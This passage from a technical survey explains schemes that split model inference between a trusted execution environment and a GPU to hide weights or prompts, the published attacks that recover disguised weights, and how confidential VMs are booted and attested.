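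Intermediate values must be hidden in both cases, because an attacker who sees a layer's input and output can work out its weights. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) therefore masks the values between layers but not the model's input or final output, which the device's owner already knows.

### How Slalom hides the input

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) described the design that many later schemes build on. It provides input privacy and integrity but gives the GPU the weights in plaintext. Slalom handles each linear layer, with weights W, as follows.

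1. Before a request arrives, the TEE generates a random mask r and computes rW.
2. When the layer's input x is ready, the TEE sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (x + r)W.
4. The TEE subtracts rW, which leaves xW.
5. The TEE checks the answer, applies the layer's non-linear function and continues to the next layer with a new mask.

Suppose W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], x = (2, 3) and r = (5, 4), and all arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The TEE has already computed rW = (17, 26). It sends x + r = (7, 7) to the GPU, which returns (28, 42). The TEE then subtracts (17, 26) to get xW = (11, 16).

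The message (7, 7) reveals nothing about x, because the mask is equally likely to be any pair of numbers from 0 to 96 and every possible x could have produced the same message. The result is still correct when the masked values wrap around. If r were (96, 95), the GPU would receive (1, 1) and return (4, 6), and the TEE would subtract (90, 87) and again get (11, 16).

The TEE must use each mask only once. If it used the same mask for two inputs, the host could subtract one masked input from the other and learn the difference between the original inputs.

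### How Slalom checks the answer

The TEE could check the GPU's answer by repeating the multiplication, but then it would gain nothing from the GPU. Slalom instead uses a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To check whether C = AB, the TEE picks a random vector s and tests whether

Cs = A(Bs).

For n × n matrices, this test takes 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing AB the standard way. A correct answer always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values each entry of the random vector s can take. Repeating the test k times with new random vectors lowers this limit to 1/|S|ᵏ.

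Because the weights don't change during inference, Slalom can compute Ws in advance. It then only has to compare y·s with x·(Ws), where y is the claimed value of xW. In the example above, let s = (2, 5), so Ws = (12, 26). For the correct y = (11, 16), both products equal 102, or 5 modulo 97. If the GPU returned y = (11, 17) instead, y·s would be 107, or 10 modulo 97, and the test would fail.

With 97 possible values, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 97 chance of passing. Slalom chooses from about a million values and runs the test twice on each layer. For a network with 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong result is less than 1 in 22 billion. The vector s has to stay secret because an attacker who knew s could make the GPU return an error that cancels out in the test.

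Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on an early SGX processor with an ordinary NVIDIA GPU. For VGG16, Slalom had 20.3 times the throughput of running the whole network in the enclave when it only checked the GPU's answers, and 10.7 times when it also masked the inputs. Some of this gain came from avoiding SGX's slow paging, because the values used for checking take up 36 megabytes, while the weights take up about 550. The figures exclude the time spent preparing the masks.

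### How later schemes hide the weights

The simplest way to protect weights is to keep some layers entirely in the TEE and run the others on the GPU. DarkneTZ keeps the last layers inside, and Serdab keeps the first ones. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes two variations, AegisDNN and eNNclave. AegisDNN estimates how critical each layer is and protects as much as a time limit allows. eNNclave uses public weights from other models in the layers it runs on the GPU, which lowers accuracy.

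Apart from eNNclave, these schemes leave the GPU's share of the model readable, and protecting more of the model requires more work on the CPU. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that keeping just one layer of Llama 2 7B in the TEE puts about 3 percent of the computation there.

Other schemes disguise the weights they send to the GPU. The obvious disguise, adding a random matrix R to W, saves the TEE no computation, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. The GPU would return X(W + R), and the TEE would have to subtract XR, which takes as much work to compute as XW. Designers therefore look for disguises that the TEE can remove with little computation.

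**ShadowNet** multiplies each column of weights by a secret number and adds a random column. In an image classifier the columns are filters, but the arithmetic is the same. For the earlier W, with columns (1, 3) and (2, 4), the secret numbers 2 and 3 and the random column (1, 1) give the disguised columns (3, 7) and (7, 13). For x = (2, 3), the GPU returns 27 and 53. It also multiplies x by the random column, which gives 5. The TEE computes (27 − 5)/2 = 11 and (53 − 5)/3 = 16.

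To limit the extra computation, ShadowNet uses only a few random columns, each of which disguises several real ones. It shuffles the real and random columns together so that an attacker who controls the GPU can't tell which are random. In one example, a layer grows from 64 filters to 76. ShadowNet also adds a Slalom-style mask to the input of each layer except the first.

**Soter** multiplies all of an operator's weights by one secret number, and the TEE divides the result by that number. By default, Soter sends a random 80 percent of the suitable operators to the GPU and keeps the rest in the TEE. The scaling takes very little compute, but it leaves the ratios between an operator's weights visible.

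Soter also assigns a secret number to operators inside the TEE. If the TEE instead removed the secret number, applied ReLU and sent the result back out, the host could calculate the number by comparing the values entering and leaving the TEE.

To check the integrity of the GPU's results, Soter sends hidden test inputs along with the user's data. For each operator that runs on the GPU, it prepares ten random inputs and their correct outputs. During inference, it creates test inputs by combining some of the prepared inputs with random coefficients. Because the operator is linear, the same combination of the stored outputs gives the expected answer. Freivalds' test offers a stronger guarantee because it checks the actual result, whereas Soter's method works only if the test inputs are indistinguishable from real data.

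**TransLinkGuard** secretly reorders the rows of each weight matrix. Reordering the input the same way keeps the output unchanged. Swapping the two rows in the example gives [[3, 4], [1, 2]], and the swapped input (3, 2) still produces (11, 16). A matrix with 4,096 rows has too many possible orders to guess.

The TEE changes the order of the values between layers. TransLinkGuard adds a random mask to the values first, because a host that saw the same numbers before and after the change could match them and work out the order. Li and colleagues calculate that the TEE performs less than 0.1 percent of the model's arithmetic, but they didn't measure running times, and they assume that someone has computed the effect of each mask in advance.

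**SLIP** breaks each weight matrix into components by singular value decomposition, which ranks them by how much they contribute. In language models, these contributions fall off quickly. According to *SLIP* (2024), the trusted side can therefore keep a small but essential part and send out the rest. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) adds formal definitions, under which a split is safe if the part sent out gives a thief no advantage over someone who can only query the model.

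Researchers have since found attacks on several of these schemes. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) call the schemes' shared pattern "mask, offload, restore" in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*.

| System | Protects | Mask | Offloaded work | Restoration in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Input, integrity | Add r to the input | (x + r)W | Subtract rW |
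| ShadowNet | Weights | Scale the columns of W, add random columns and shuffle; add r to the input | Multiplication by the disguised and random columns | Unshuffle, subtract the random columns' results, divide by the secret numbers, subtract rW |
| Soter | Weights, integrity | Multiply W by a secret number μ | x(μW), plus hidden tests | Divide by μ and check the tests |
| TransLinkGuard | Weights | Reorder the rows of W; add r to the input and reorder it to match | Multiplication by the reordered weights | Subtract rW and reorder for the next layer |
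| SLIP | Weights | Hold back part of W; add r to the input | (x + r) times the rest of W | Subtract r times the rest of W, add the secret part's result |

### The cost of a fresh mask

Every scheme in the table except Soter needs rW or something like it, and computing rW for a new r takes as many multiplications as computing xW. A TEE that computed rW during inference might as well compute xW itself. A faster processor wouldn't change this, because it would speed up both equally.

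Saini and colleagues timed a scheme like TransLinkGuard's in an SGX enclave, using Llama 3 8B. Computing the effect of a fresh mask took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over 2 seconds per token. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds. Their code used a single thread, so a better library would be faster, but it would still have to do the multiplications.

Designers therefore compute rW in advance. Slalom and ShadowNet prepare a supply of single-use masks. Using each mask only once keeps it secure but doesn't reduce the TEE's total work. Tramèr and Boneh recommend precomputation for services that receive requests at irregular intervals, so that the TEE can prepare masks when it is idle. A server that is busy all day would run out of masks. Precomputation also doesn't suit training, because the weights change after every batch, which makes the stored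 values of rW useless.

Storage is another problem. For Llama 3 8B, the stored results for all the weight matrices in its layers would take up roughly 5.5 megabytes per token at four bytes per number, so a 1,000-token prompt would use up 5.5 gigabytes. ShadowNet has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its mask data for the image classifier MobileNets takes up 37 megabytes, about twice as much as the model, and loading it adds around 200 milliseconds per image.

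A faster method is to store a few masks and their effects, then combine them with random coefficients for each request. With ten stored masks, Saini and colleagues reduced the time per layer from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds and the wait for the first token to 3.61 seconds. The memory needed per layer fell from 224 to 0.7 megabytes. However, the resulting masks are all combinations of the same ten vectors, and this pattern is enough to break the scheme.

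Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, avoid rW altogether. GELO protects prompts when the weights are public. It stacks the values for many tokens into a matrix H and multiplies it by a fresh secret matrix A, which mixes the tokens together. The GPU computes (AH)W, and the TEE multiplies the result by the inverse of A:

A⁻¹((AH)W) = HW.

Mixing takes less computation than the multiplication it hides, as long as the batch has far fewer tokens than W has columns. In a controlled test on Llama 2 7B, mixing added 20 to 30 percent to the computation.

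GELO's guarantee is weaker than Slalom's. A Slalom mask hides everything about the input, but GELO relies on mixed signals being hard to separate. If A is a rotation, which is the fastest choice, the GPU can still calculate some statistics of H. Belikov and Fedotov hide these statistics by adding random rows to the batch. They also mix tokens from several users and keep the first few layers and the last one in the TEE.

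### Turning decimals into whole numbers

Masks work poorly with floating-point numbers, which neural networks normally use. A small mask reveals roughly how large the input is. Because floating-point numbers store a limited number of digits, a large mask pushes out the input's last digits, and subtracting the mask later doesn't restore them.

Slalom therefore quantizes inputs and weights by multiplying each value by 256 and rounding to the nearest whole number, so 0.3 becomes 77. It then computes modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, or about 16.8 million. The integers modulo a prime form a finite field, in which masks can be perfectly random and Freivalds' test works exactly. The prime must be larger than any value the network produces, or results would wrap around and be wrong.

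Rounding reduced the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's image classifiers by less than 0.5 percent, but it seems to affect language models more. SpliTEE reports an accuracy loss of up to 1.9 percent for TwinShield, which extends Slalom's method to language models. It also reports that answers changed substantially in its own tests of Slalom's method.

SpliTEE keeps numbers in floating point and masks them with random noise of limited size. It calculates how much noise it needs using differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what an observer can learn from noisy data. More noise hides the prompt better but causes larger rounding errors, so SpliTEE uses an amount that leaves the model's answers unaffected. It assumes that the GPU computes correctly, so it doesn't need Freivalds' test.

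SpliTEE was up to 43 percent faster than an adapted version of Slalom and nearly twice as fast as running the whole model in TDX. The gain is modest even though the GPU is at least ten times faster than the CPU, probably because much of the work stays on the CPU and data has to move between the two so often.

### Traffic at every layer

The TEE needs the output of one layer before it can mask the input to the next, so a split model sends data to the GPU and back many times. Slalom moves more than 50 megabytes to classify one image with VGG16. Tramèr and Boneh accept this much data transfer because the TEE and the GPU are in the same machine.

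Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and the TEE would have to send masked data and wait four times in each. That makes 128 round trips and about 9 megabytes of traffic per token, at four bytes per number. The round trips are probably the greater problem for short prompts, because each one has a fixed delay.

In Soter's measurements, moving between the enclave and the GPU took a larger share of the running time in deeper models, rising from 2 percent for VGG19, which has 19 layers, to 17 percent for ResNet-152, which has 152. In all six models tested, the operators kept in the enclave took more than half of the total time.

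ShadowNet gained even less from its GPU. It ran on a phone-class development board with Arm's TrustZone, a TEE for mobile chips. Inference with ShadowNet on the CPU took 61 to 221 percent longer than with the unprotected models. Moving the linear layers to the GPU cut inference time by 9 to 13 percent for three models but increased it by 12 percent for the fourth, ResNet-44.

The delays get worse when the trusted side is far from the GPU. *SLIP* identifies the network as the main source of delay when the trusted side is a remote server, and data transfer took up most of the time in a remote prototype of GELO. Belikov and Fedotov designed GELO for clusters where a few GPUs have a confidential mode and many don't. The confidential GPUs act as the TEE, so the steps that stay inside it no longer have to run on a CPU.

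## Do the splitting schemes keep the weights secret?

Most of the fast splitting schemes don't keep the weights secret, at least when the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. The TEE has to undo the obfuscation of the weights with very little computation, so the obfuscation needs a simple structure, which an attacker who controls the GPU can exploit.

An attacker can steal a model by recovering its exact weights or by building an imitation that performs about as well with different weights. An imitation may be enough to hurt the owner's business. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the imitation's accuracy is no more than five percentage points below the original's.

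Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers and train a public model on them, so no disguise of the weights can prevent all imitation. Zhou and colleagues measured how accurate these copies are when the attacker ignores the disguised weights. With labeled data amounting to 1 percent of the original training set, the public models averaged 62.5 percent accuracy across ten combinations of model and task, compared with 91.1 percent for an attacker with the unprotected weights. A good disguise should therefore keep attackers close to 62.5 percent.

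### Hiding only some of the weights

Schemes such as DarkneTZ keep a few layers in the TEE and leave the rest readable. An attacker can often approximate the hidden layers, because many companies fine-tune a public model (train it further on their own data), and this usually changes the weights only slightly. The attacker can copy the exposed layers, take the missing layers from the public model, and train the result briefly.

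Zhang, Gong and colleagues found in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) that the layer-splitting schemes they examined left models open to theft. Saini and colleagues describe this kind of attack as one where the attacker infers the shielded parts by comparison with a known public model. Belikov and Fedotov also call splitting by layers inherently vulnerable when the attacker has such a model.

NNSplitter (2023) hides individual weights instead of layers. It changes about 0.002 percent of the weights and keeps the original values in the TEE. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an attacker who trained the altered model directly averaged only 39.6 percent accuracy. However, nearly every weight was still exposed, and an attack that repaired the altered ones reached 90.5 percent, less than one percentage point below the result with unprotected weights.

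### Masks made from a few stored vectors

To avoid computing the effect of a fresh mask each time, a TEE can store K masks and combine them with random coefficients. Saini and colleagues showed that this shortcut breaks the protection.

If the stored masks are n₁ to n_K, every new mask has the form

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K.

The mask stays within a K-dimensional space whatever coefficients the TEE picks, so any K + 1 masks are linearly dependent, which means at least one is a linear combination of the others. In a true one-time pad, the masks are independent of one another.

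Suppose the input is x = (2, 3), the TEE stores only the mask (5, 4), and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The GPU receives (7, 7) if the mask's coefficient is 1 and (12, 11) if it is 2. In both cases, four times the first number minus five times the second is −7. The mask cancels out of this calculation, so the GPU's owner learns that 4x₁ − 5x₂ = −7 without knowing the coefficient.

In LLaMA-3 8B, the masked vectors have 14,336 entries. With ten stored masks, 14,326 independent combinations of those entries pass through unmasked. An attacker first has to find the space that contains the masks, but if K masks are stored, slightly more than K samples are enough. In Saini and colleagues' simulations, the attack always failed with fewer than K samples and always succeeded once the attacker had identified the whole space.

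TransLinkGuard uses masks to hide the secret order in which it rearranges the values between layers. An attacker who can cancel the masks can see the order and recover the original weights exactly, without needing a public model. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B had the same 82.34 percent accuracy as the original on the math test GSM8K. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the TEE.

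| Model | Entries in each masked vector | Time to recover one layer's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes |

These times are for a single-threaded program. At that rate, all 32 layers of the 8B model would take a little over three hours.

Storing more masks only delays the attack, because the attack time grows in proportion to the number of stored masks, K. Memory also limits K, to about 56 for LLaMA-3 8B in a TEE with 128 megabytes. Combining a random subset of the stored masks each time doesn't help either, because the results stay in the space spanned by those masks.

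Saini and colleagues ran the attack on their own simulation of TransLinkGuard. It applies only if the TEE reuses stored masks, and the attacker has to send the TEE chosen values instead of the ones the model would produce. The TEE could check for unusual inputs, which would make the attack harder but would not fix the flaw.

Slalom and ShadowNet use single-use masks, which avoid the problem, but the TEE can't compute them quickly enough during inference. A trusted server could prepare the masks and send them to the device, but the device would then depend on its network connection.

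The same flaw defeats the integrity checks in Soter and in TSQP, a 2025 scheme for networks with low-precision weights. Both rely on hidden test inputs. Soter builds every test by combining the same ten prepared inputs, so the tests all lie in a ten-dimensional space that real data almost never falls in. A dishonest GPU operator can therefore recognize the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Slalom's check doesn't have this weakness because it never sends test inputs to the GPU.

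### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

Some schemes disguise weights by reordering the columns of a matrix or multiplying each column by a secret number. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is weak because each column, treated as a vector, still points along the same line. Reordering changes only where the columns sit in the matrix, and multiplying changes their lengths. For example, doubling (1, 3) gives (2, 6), which has the same direction.

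Fine-tuning also changes the directions very little. ArrowMatch, the attack in *Game of Arrows*, compares each disguised column with the columns of the public model and pairs those whose directions are most alike. The attacker then uses some of the protected model's answers to adjust the lengths, which produces an imitation of that model.

Wang and colleagues proposed a defense called ArrowCloak, which also changes the directions. It multiplies each column wᵢ by a secret number pᵢ and adds a secret multiple qᵢ of one shared vector v:

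pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.

ArrowCloak adds a multiple of a vector v to each column of the weight matrix, then shuffles the columns. To undo the addition, the TEE multiplies the input by v once and subtracts the right multiple from each result. In BERT-base, a small language model, this takes about 0.2 percent of the arithmetic needed to run the protected multiplications in the TEE. Against ArrowCloak, the ArrowMatch attack did roughly as well as an attacker who ignores the disguised weights.

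A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of the same vector v to every column, so the additions form a matrix of rank one. Because v is a sum of many columns of weights, it tends to be much longer than any one of them and creates the strongest pattern in the disguised matrix.

Singular value decomposition finds this pattern, which reveals the direction of v. In three models that Liu and colleagues examined, the estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees. Each column has hundreds of dimensions, so removing this one direction leaves nearly all of the column intact, and an attacker can again match the columns to the public model.

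The ArrowRevelio attack matched 99.92 to 100 percent of the columns in six tests covering image and text classification, image segmentation and image generation. The recovered classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4 to 99.5 percent of inputs. Recovery was less precise for image generation, where the pictures kept their main subject but differed in details such as backgrounds. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base. It needed neither training data nor outputs from the model.

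ArrowRevelio uses the public model to work out how to remove the disguise from the weights. It doesn't recover the original weights exactly, but the result is closer to a copy than an imitation because it keeps the disguised model's own values, including most of what fine-tuning changed.

#### The failed hardness argument

ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that breaking it would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard, and many encryption schemes depend on that.

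Liu and colleagues found that ArrowCloak's security argument runs in the wrong direction. The designers needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Instead, they showed that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a form that resembles LWE, which proves little because easy problems can also take that form. Converting to whole numbers also introduces a scaling error, and the matrices aren't random and independent as LWE requires.

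The designers had checked that the changes made by fine-tuning look like the random errors in LWE. Liu and colleagues therefore built a model in which those changes really were random, and the attack still matched 99.9 percent of the columns.

#### Adding more mask directions

An obvious fix is to use several shared vectors instead of one. With 64 vectors on BERT-base, the recovered model still agreed with the original on 95.5 percent of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48 percent, about what guessing would achieve on a task with two possible answers. But with that many vectors, the TEE had to do as much arithmetic to remove the mask as it would to run the protected multiplications itself.

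### Why combining the tricks doesn't help

Zhou and colleagues asked whether any combination of the known disguises would be safe. They found that seven published schemes use only four building blocks. In the table, W is the weight matrix.

| Building block | Disguised weights | Used by | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, Π | WΠ | TransLinkGuard | Every column, in a different position |
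| Scaling, D | WD | Soter, TSQP | The direction of every column |
| Sparse mask, S | W + S | NNSplitter | Nearly every entry of each column |
| Low-rank mask, L | W + L | LoRO | The part of each column outside a small subspace |

LoRO (2025) adds a mask like ArrowCloak's but with several shared vectors. ArrowCloak itself combines a low-rank mask with scaling and permutation.

Schemes can apply these building blocks in any order and any number of times, but Zhou and colleagues proved that the result always simplifies to

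(W + S + L)DΠ.

The proof uses ordinary matrix algebra. Two successive permutations equal one permutation, and two successive scalings equal one scaling. A scheme can swap the order of scaling and permutation by adjusting the secret numbers. Sparse masks stay sparse and low-rank masks stay low-rank after reordering and rescaling. Extra rounds therefore don't create a new kind of disguise. Zhou and colleagues call this formula the "security boundary" of the four building blocks. The term refers to the most general disguise the blocks can produce and doesn't imply that the disguise is safe.

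The formula still leaves column directions largely visible. Permutation and scaling never mix one column with another. A sparse mask changes too few entries to change a column's direction much, and a low-rank mask affects only a few dimensions. For example, a rank-2 mask on columns with 768 entries leaves 766 dimensions of each column unaffected.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secrets regularly can weaken these schemes, although replacing keys often is normally good practice. Each new set of secrets gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights, with the low-rank mask covering a different small part. The attacker may find in one version what the mask hides in another, and four versions are enough to remove the mask.

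### The Collapse attack

Zhou and colleagues used these observations to build an attack called Collapse. It lines up several disguised versions, removes the low-rank mask, matches the columns to the public model, and repairs the remaining errors by training on at most 1 percent of the original amount of task data.

The tests of Collapse used BERT-Base, the image classifier ViT-Base, and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The targets were NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and the combination of all four building blocks. Collapse reached an average accuracy between 90.0 and 90.6 percent against every target, compared with 91.1 percent for an attacker who had the unprotected weights. In all 60 individual results, Collapse came within three percentage points of that attacker.

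The table shows average accuracy by model. "Full combination" means all four building blocks together, and the last column is for a new defense that Zhou and colleagues propose.

| Model | Attacker ignores the disguised weights | Collapse against the full combination | Attacker has the unprotected weights | Collapse against the new defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 68% | 91% | 90% | 53% |
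| BERT-Base | 56% | 89% | 89% | 48% (two of three tasks) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60% | 89% | 90% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 92% | 94% | 69% |

Collapse is designed to produce a good imitation of the model, but it succeeds mostly by recovering the disguised weights. On BERT-Base, it restored the column order perfectly and found more than 99 percent of the entries that the sparse mask had changed, so training only had to correct small errors.

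The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, every task was classification, and each accuracy figure comes from a single run. The algebra applies equally to larger models, but nobody has shown how well a chatbot would generate text with recovered weights.

### A defense that mixes columns

Zhou and colleagues' proposed defense adds two building blocks. One replaces each column with a combination of a few real columns (two in their tests). The other also mixes the rows, which requires the TEE to mix the input to match.

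The TEE can easily undo the mixing of columns. Let W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and let the secret mixing matrix be M = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. The GPU receives WM = [[3, 5], [7, 11]], and neither of its columns points in the same direction as a column of W. For the input (2, 3), the GPU returns (27, 43). The TEE multiplies this by the inverse of M, [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], and gets the correct answer, (11, 16). For a large matrix, M consists mostly of zeros, so this step takes little computation.

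In a prototype that ran the trusted part in Occlum, one block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds with the new defense and 923 with ArrowCloak. GPU computation took less than 5 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent transferring data and recovering the results in the TEE.

Against the new defense, Collapse reached an average accuracy of 62.2 percent, about the same as an attacker who ignores the disguised weights. On one task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, Collapse reached 67 percent, compared with 51 percent for that attacker. On ViT-Base it did worse than that attacker, probably because badly recovered weights are a poorer starting point for training than the public model.

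These results are weak evidence that the defense is secure, because Collapse relies on the columns staying separate and the new defense was designed to mix them. Zhou and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the mixing, and they claim no general security for the defense. ArrowCloak had similar evidence when it stopped ArrowMatch, but it failed once someone designed an attack for it.

Mixing columns doesn't guarantee secrecy. An earlier scheme, GroupCover, mixes whole groups of weight vectors, chosen by how close the vectors are to one another. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the public model to guess which vectors belong together.

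### When the defenses still have value

Most of these attacks depend on a public model that closely resembles the secret one.

| Attack | Needs the related public model? | Needs task data or the model's answers? | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saini and colleagues' attack on reused masks | No | No | The exact weights |
| ArrowMatch | Yes | Yes | An imitation |
| ArrowRevelio | Yes | No | A close copy of the weights |
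| Collapse | Yes | Yes | An imitation built from recovered weights |

To test how close the public model has to be, Liu and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2 using a different public model with the same architecture, which someone else had trained from scratch. ArrowRevelio matched only 0.09 percent of the columns, and the recovered model's accuracy was 52 percent, compared with 91 percent with the right public model.

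A company that trains a model from scratch and never publishes an early version is much safer from direction matching. It still has to avoid reusing masks, and a later release of a related model could expose weights that attackers had already recorded. A company that fine-tunes an open model has little protection, because attackers can often identify the original.

Some schemes remain untested. Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that use masks but didn't test an attack on it. SLIP's formal security definitions are a better starting point than a list of failed attacks. ShadowNet looks weaker because the GPU processes some of the random columns that disguise the weights. Zhou and colleagues note that this gives an attacker extra information, but they didn't test ShadowNet either.

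The best argument for continuing this work is that many devices have no alternative accelerator. A confidential GPU can run the whole model in protected hardware, but Liu and colleagues note that mature support is mostly limited to recent NVIDIA server chips. Saini and colleagues give self-driving cars and robots as examples of systems that can't wait for a remote server. On such devices, disguising the weights at least stops casual copying, since a copy is useless until someone removes the disguise. An owner whose business depends on keeping the weights secret should either keep the model off the device or run it entirely inside the TEE, even if that means using a smaller model.

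### Hiding prompts instead of weights

Belikov and Fedotov's GELO avoids the problem of hiding weights by assuming that they are public. It protects only users' prompts.

Earlier schemes such as STIP and KV-Shield protect users' data with a fixed secret reordering of the weights. If the original weights are public, anyone can compare them with the reordered ones and work out the secret order. GELO leaves the weights unchanged and mixes the tokens of every batch with a new secret matrix, so an attacker can't combine observations from several batches as Saini and colleagues did.

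Belikov and Fedotov found that, without strong protection, standard methods for separating mixed signals could partly recover the hidden values from one batch. In larger batches with only weak random rows, the best-recovered 5 percent of values had cosine similarities to the originals of about 0.97 or more, where 1 means the same direction. When the random rows were ten times as long as the real ones on average and made up 5 percent of the batch, the similarity fell below 0.28.

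A neural network trained to identify which texts were in a batch assigned 82 percent of its probability to the right texts when the random rows were weak, compared with 6 percent for guessing. Much stronger random rows reduced this to about 7 percent, even for texts the network had seen in training.

GELO's security therefore depends on choosing strong enough random rows, and the evidence for that security is that several attacks failed. The design assumes that the GPU's operator reads data but doesn't alter the results. It also needs a confidential GPU as its trusted side, so it can't be used on a phone or car that lacks one. An unoptimized remote prototype of GELO processed 669 tokens per second, compared with 3,679 for the same model running locally. Belikov and Fedotov expect better engineering to narrow the gap.

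## What runs in a confidential VM beneath its operating system?

Running a whole model inside a confidential VM avoids the weaknesses of splitting it, and developers can use PyTorch much as they would on any Linux server. But other software starts before Linux, and some of it keeps running beneath Linux with more privilege. The cloud provider usually supplies this software, and a flaw in it can expose everything above it.

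### How a confidential VM starts

1. The host loads an initial image into the guest's memory. The image usually contains OVMF (Open Virtual Machine Firmware), the counterpart of the firmware that starts a PC.
2. The hardware measures the image, and OVMF begins to run. It sets up the virtual devices and starts a boot loader such as GRUB, which loads a kernel. In a "direct boot", OVMF skips the boot loader and starts the kernel itself.
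3. The kernel unpacks the initial RAM disk, a small temporary file system.
4. A script on the RAM disk mounts the main file system, which holds the operating system's programs, PyTorch and the inference server.
5. The operating system starts, followed by the server.

According to Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, a confidential VM's launch measurement reflects the firmware, information about the guest's memory pages and the processor's starting state. By default, it leaves out the kernel, its command line, the initial RAM disk and the main file system.

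Confidential VMs rely on a chain of checks that starts with the firmware. Measuring everything at launch would be simpler, but a study of AMD's technology found that measuring and encrypting even moderately large images made startup far too slow. An image with 16 gigabytes of model weights would take even longer to start.

Scopelliti and colleagues describe how far a verifier has followed this chain with five attestation levels.

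| Level | What the verifier has checked | How |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No attestation |
| 1 | A genuine, up-to-date processor protects the VM | The report's signature and certificates |
| 2 | The firmware | The launch measurement |
| 3 | The kernel, its command line and the initial RAM disk | Hashes in the firmware, a virtual TPM or TDX's runtime registers |
| 4 | The main file system | A tree of hashes, or a log of the programs loaded |

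Stopping at level 2 gives almost no protection. An attacker can start the expected firmware with a malicious operating system, which requests an attestation report containing the attacker's own public key. The report is genuine and the firmware is correct, so the verifier opens an encrypted connection to whoever holds that key. The attacker can then receive the secrets on an unprotected computer.

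### Extending the chain to the kernel and the disk

Direct boot is the simplest way to reach level 3. The owner puts hashes of the kernel, command line and RAM disk into the measured firmware image, and the firmware won't start anything that doesn't match. The launch measurement therefore covers all three indirectly.

A more flexible method uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which on a physical computer is usually a small security chip. A virtual TPM does the same job in software. It stores keys and has registers that record what the machine has started. Software can't set these registers directly. It can only "extend" one, which replaces its value as follows:

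new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component).

A malicious kernel can add entries but can't erase the record of its own loading. The verifier computes the value that the expected components would produce if loaded in the expected order and compares it with the reported value. TDX's four runtime measurement registers work the same way.

Linux can protect the main file system with dm-verity, which checks each disk block against a tree of hashes. If the top hash is on the kernel's command line, a verifier who has checked it can rely on the whole disk. The kernel checks a block only when a program reads it, so a large file of public weights doesn't delay the launch. A dm-verity disk is read-only and doesn't hide its contents. Secret weights need an encrypted disk, and their owner should release the disk's key only after the guest has passed attestation at level 3.

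Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can also log a hash of each program as it loads. Scopelliti and colleagues warn that this log has gaps, and that an attacker may be able to change a file after it is checked but before it is used.

Even a complete chain leaves the guest open to instructions that arrive later. Many cloud images contain setup programs, such as cloud-init, that can install packages or change which SSH keys the machine accepts. Scopelliti and colleagues recommend checking these programs' configuration before they act on it and disabling any programs that aren't needed.

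### Privileged software inside the guest

For an ordinary VM, the host emulates the TPM, the interrupt controller and other devices. A confidential VM can't rely on the host for this. A virtual TPM also can't safely run in the guest's kernel, because an attacker who took over the kernel could falsify the TPM's records. It has to run in a part of the TEE that the kernel can't access.

AMD separates privileges within a confidential VM using virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. The Linux kernel's *Confidential Computing VMs*, which documents guests on Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor, describes two arrangements. In the first, the guest kernel manages everything itself and runs at VMPL 0. In the second, a helper runs at VMPL 0 and the kernel runs at VMPL 2, where it must rely on the helper for certain operations. Intel achieves the same separation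 with TD partitioning, in which the helper runs in the confidential VM and the guest's operating system runs in a second VM nested inside it.

The helper can also do work that the guest's kernel isn't built to do. When a program writes to an emulated device on an ordinary VM, the hypervisor reads the instruction from the guest's memory and acts on it. Encryption prevents this in a confidential VM, so the processor raises an exception inside the guest, where a handler determines which values to pass to the host.

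An "enlightened" kernel, one adapted to confidential hardware, contains this handler, but older versions of Linux don't. Microsoft's helper receives the exception instead, so the guest's kernel needs no handler. The helper also encrypts the guest's memory at startup, which is particularly difficult on AMD's processors, and passes on only interrupts that follow the processor's rules.

### OpenHCL and COCONUT-SVSM

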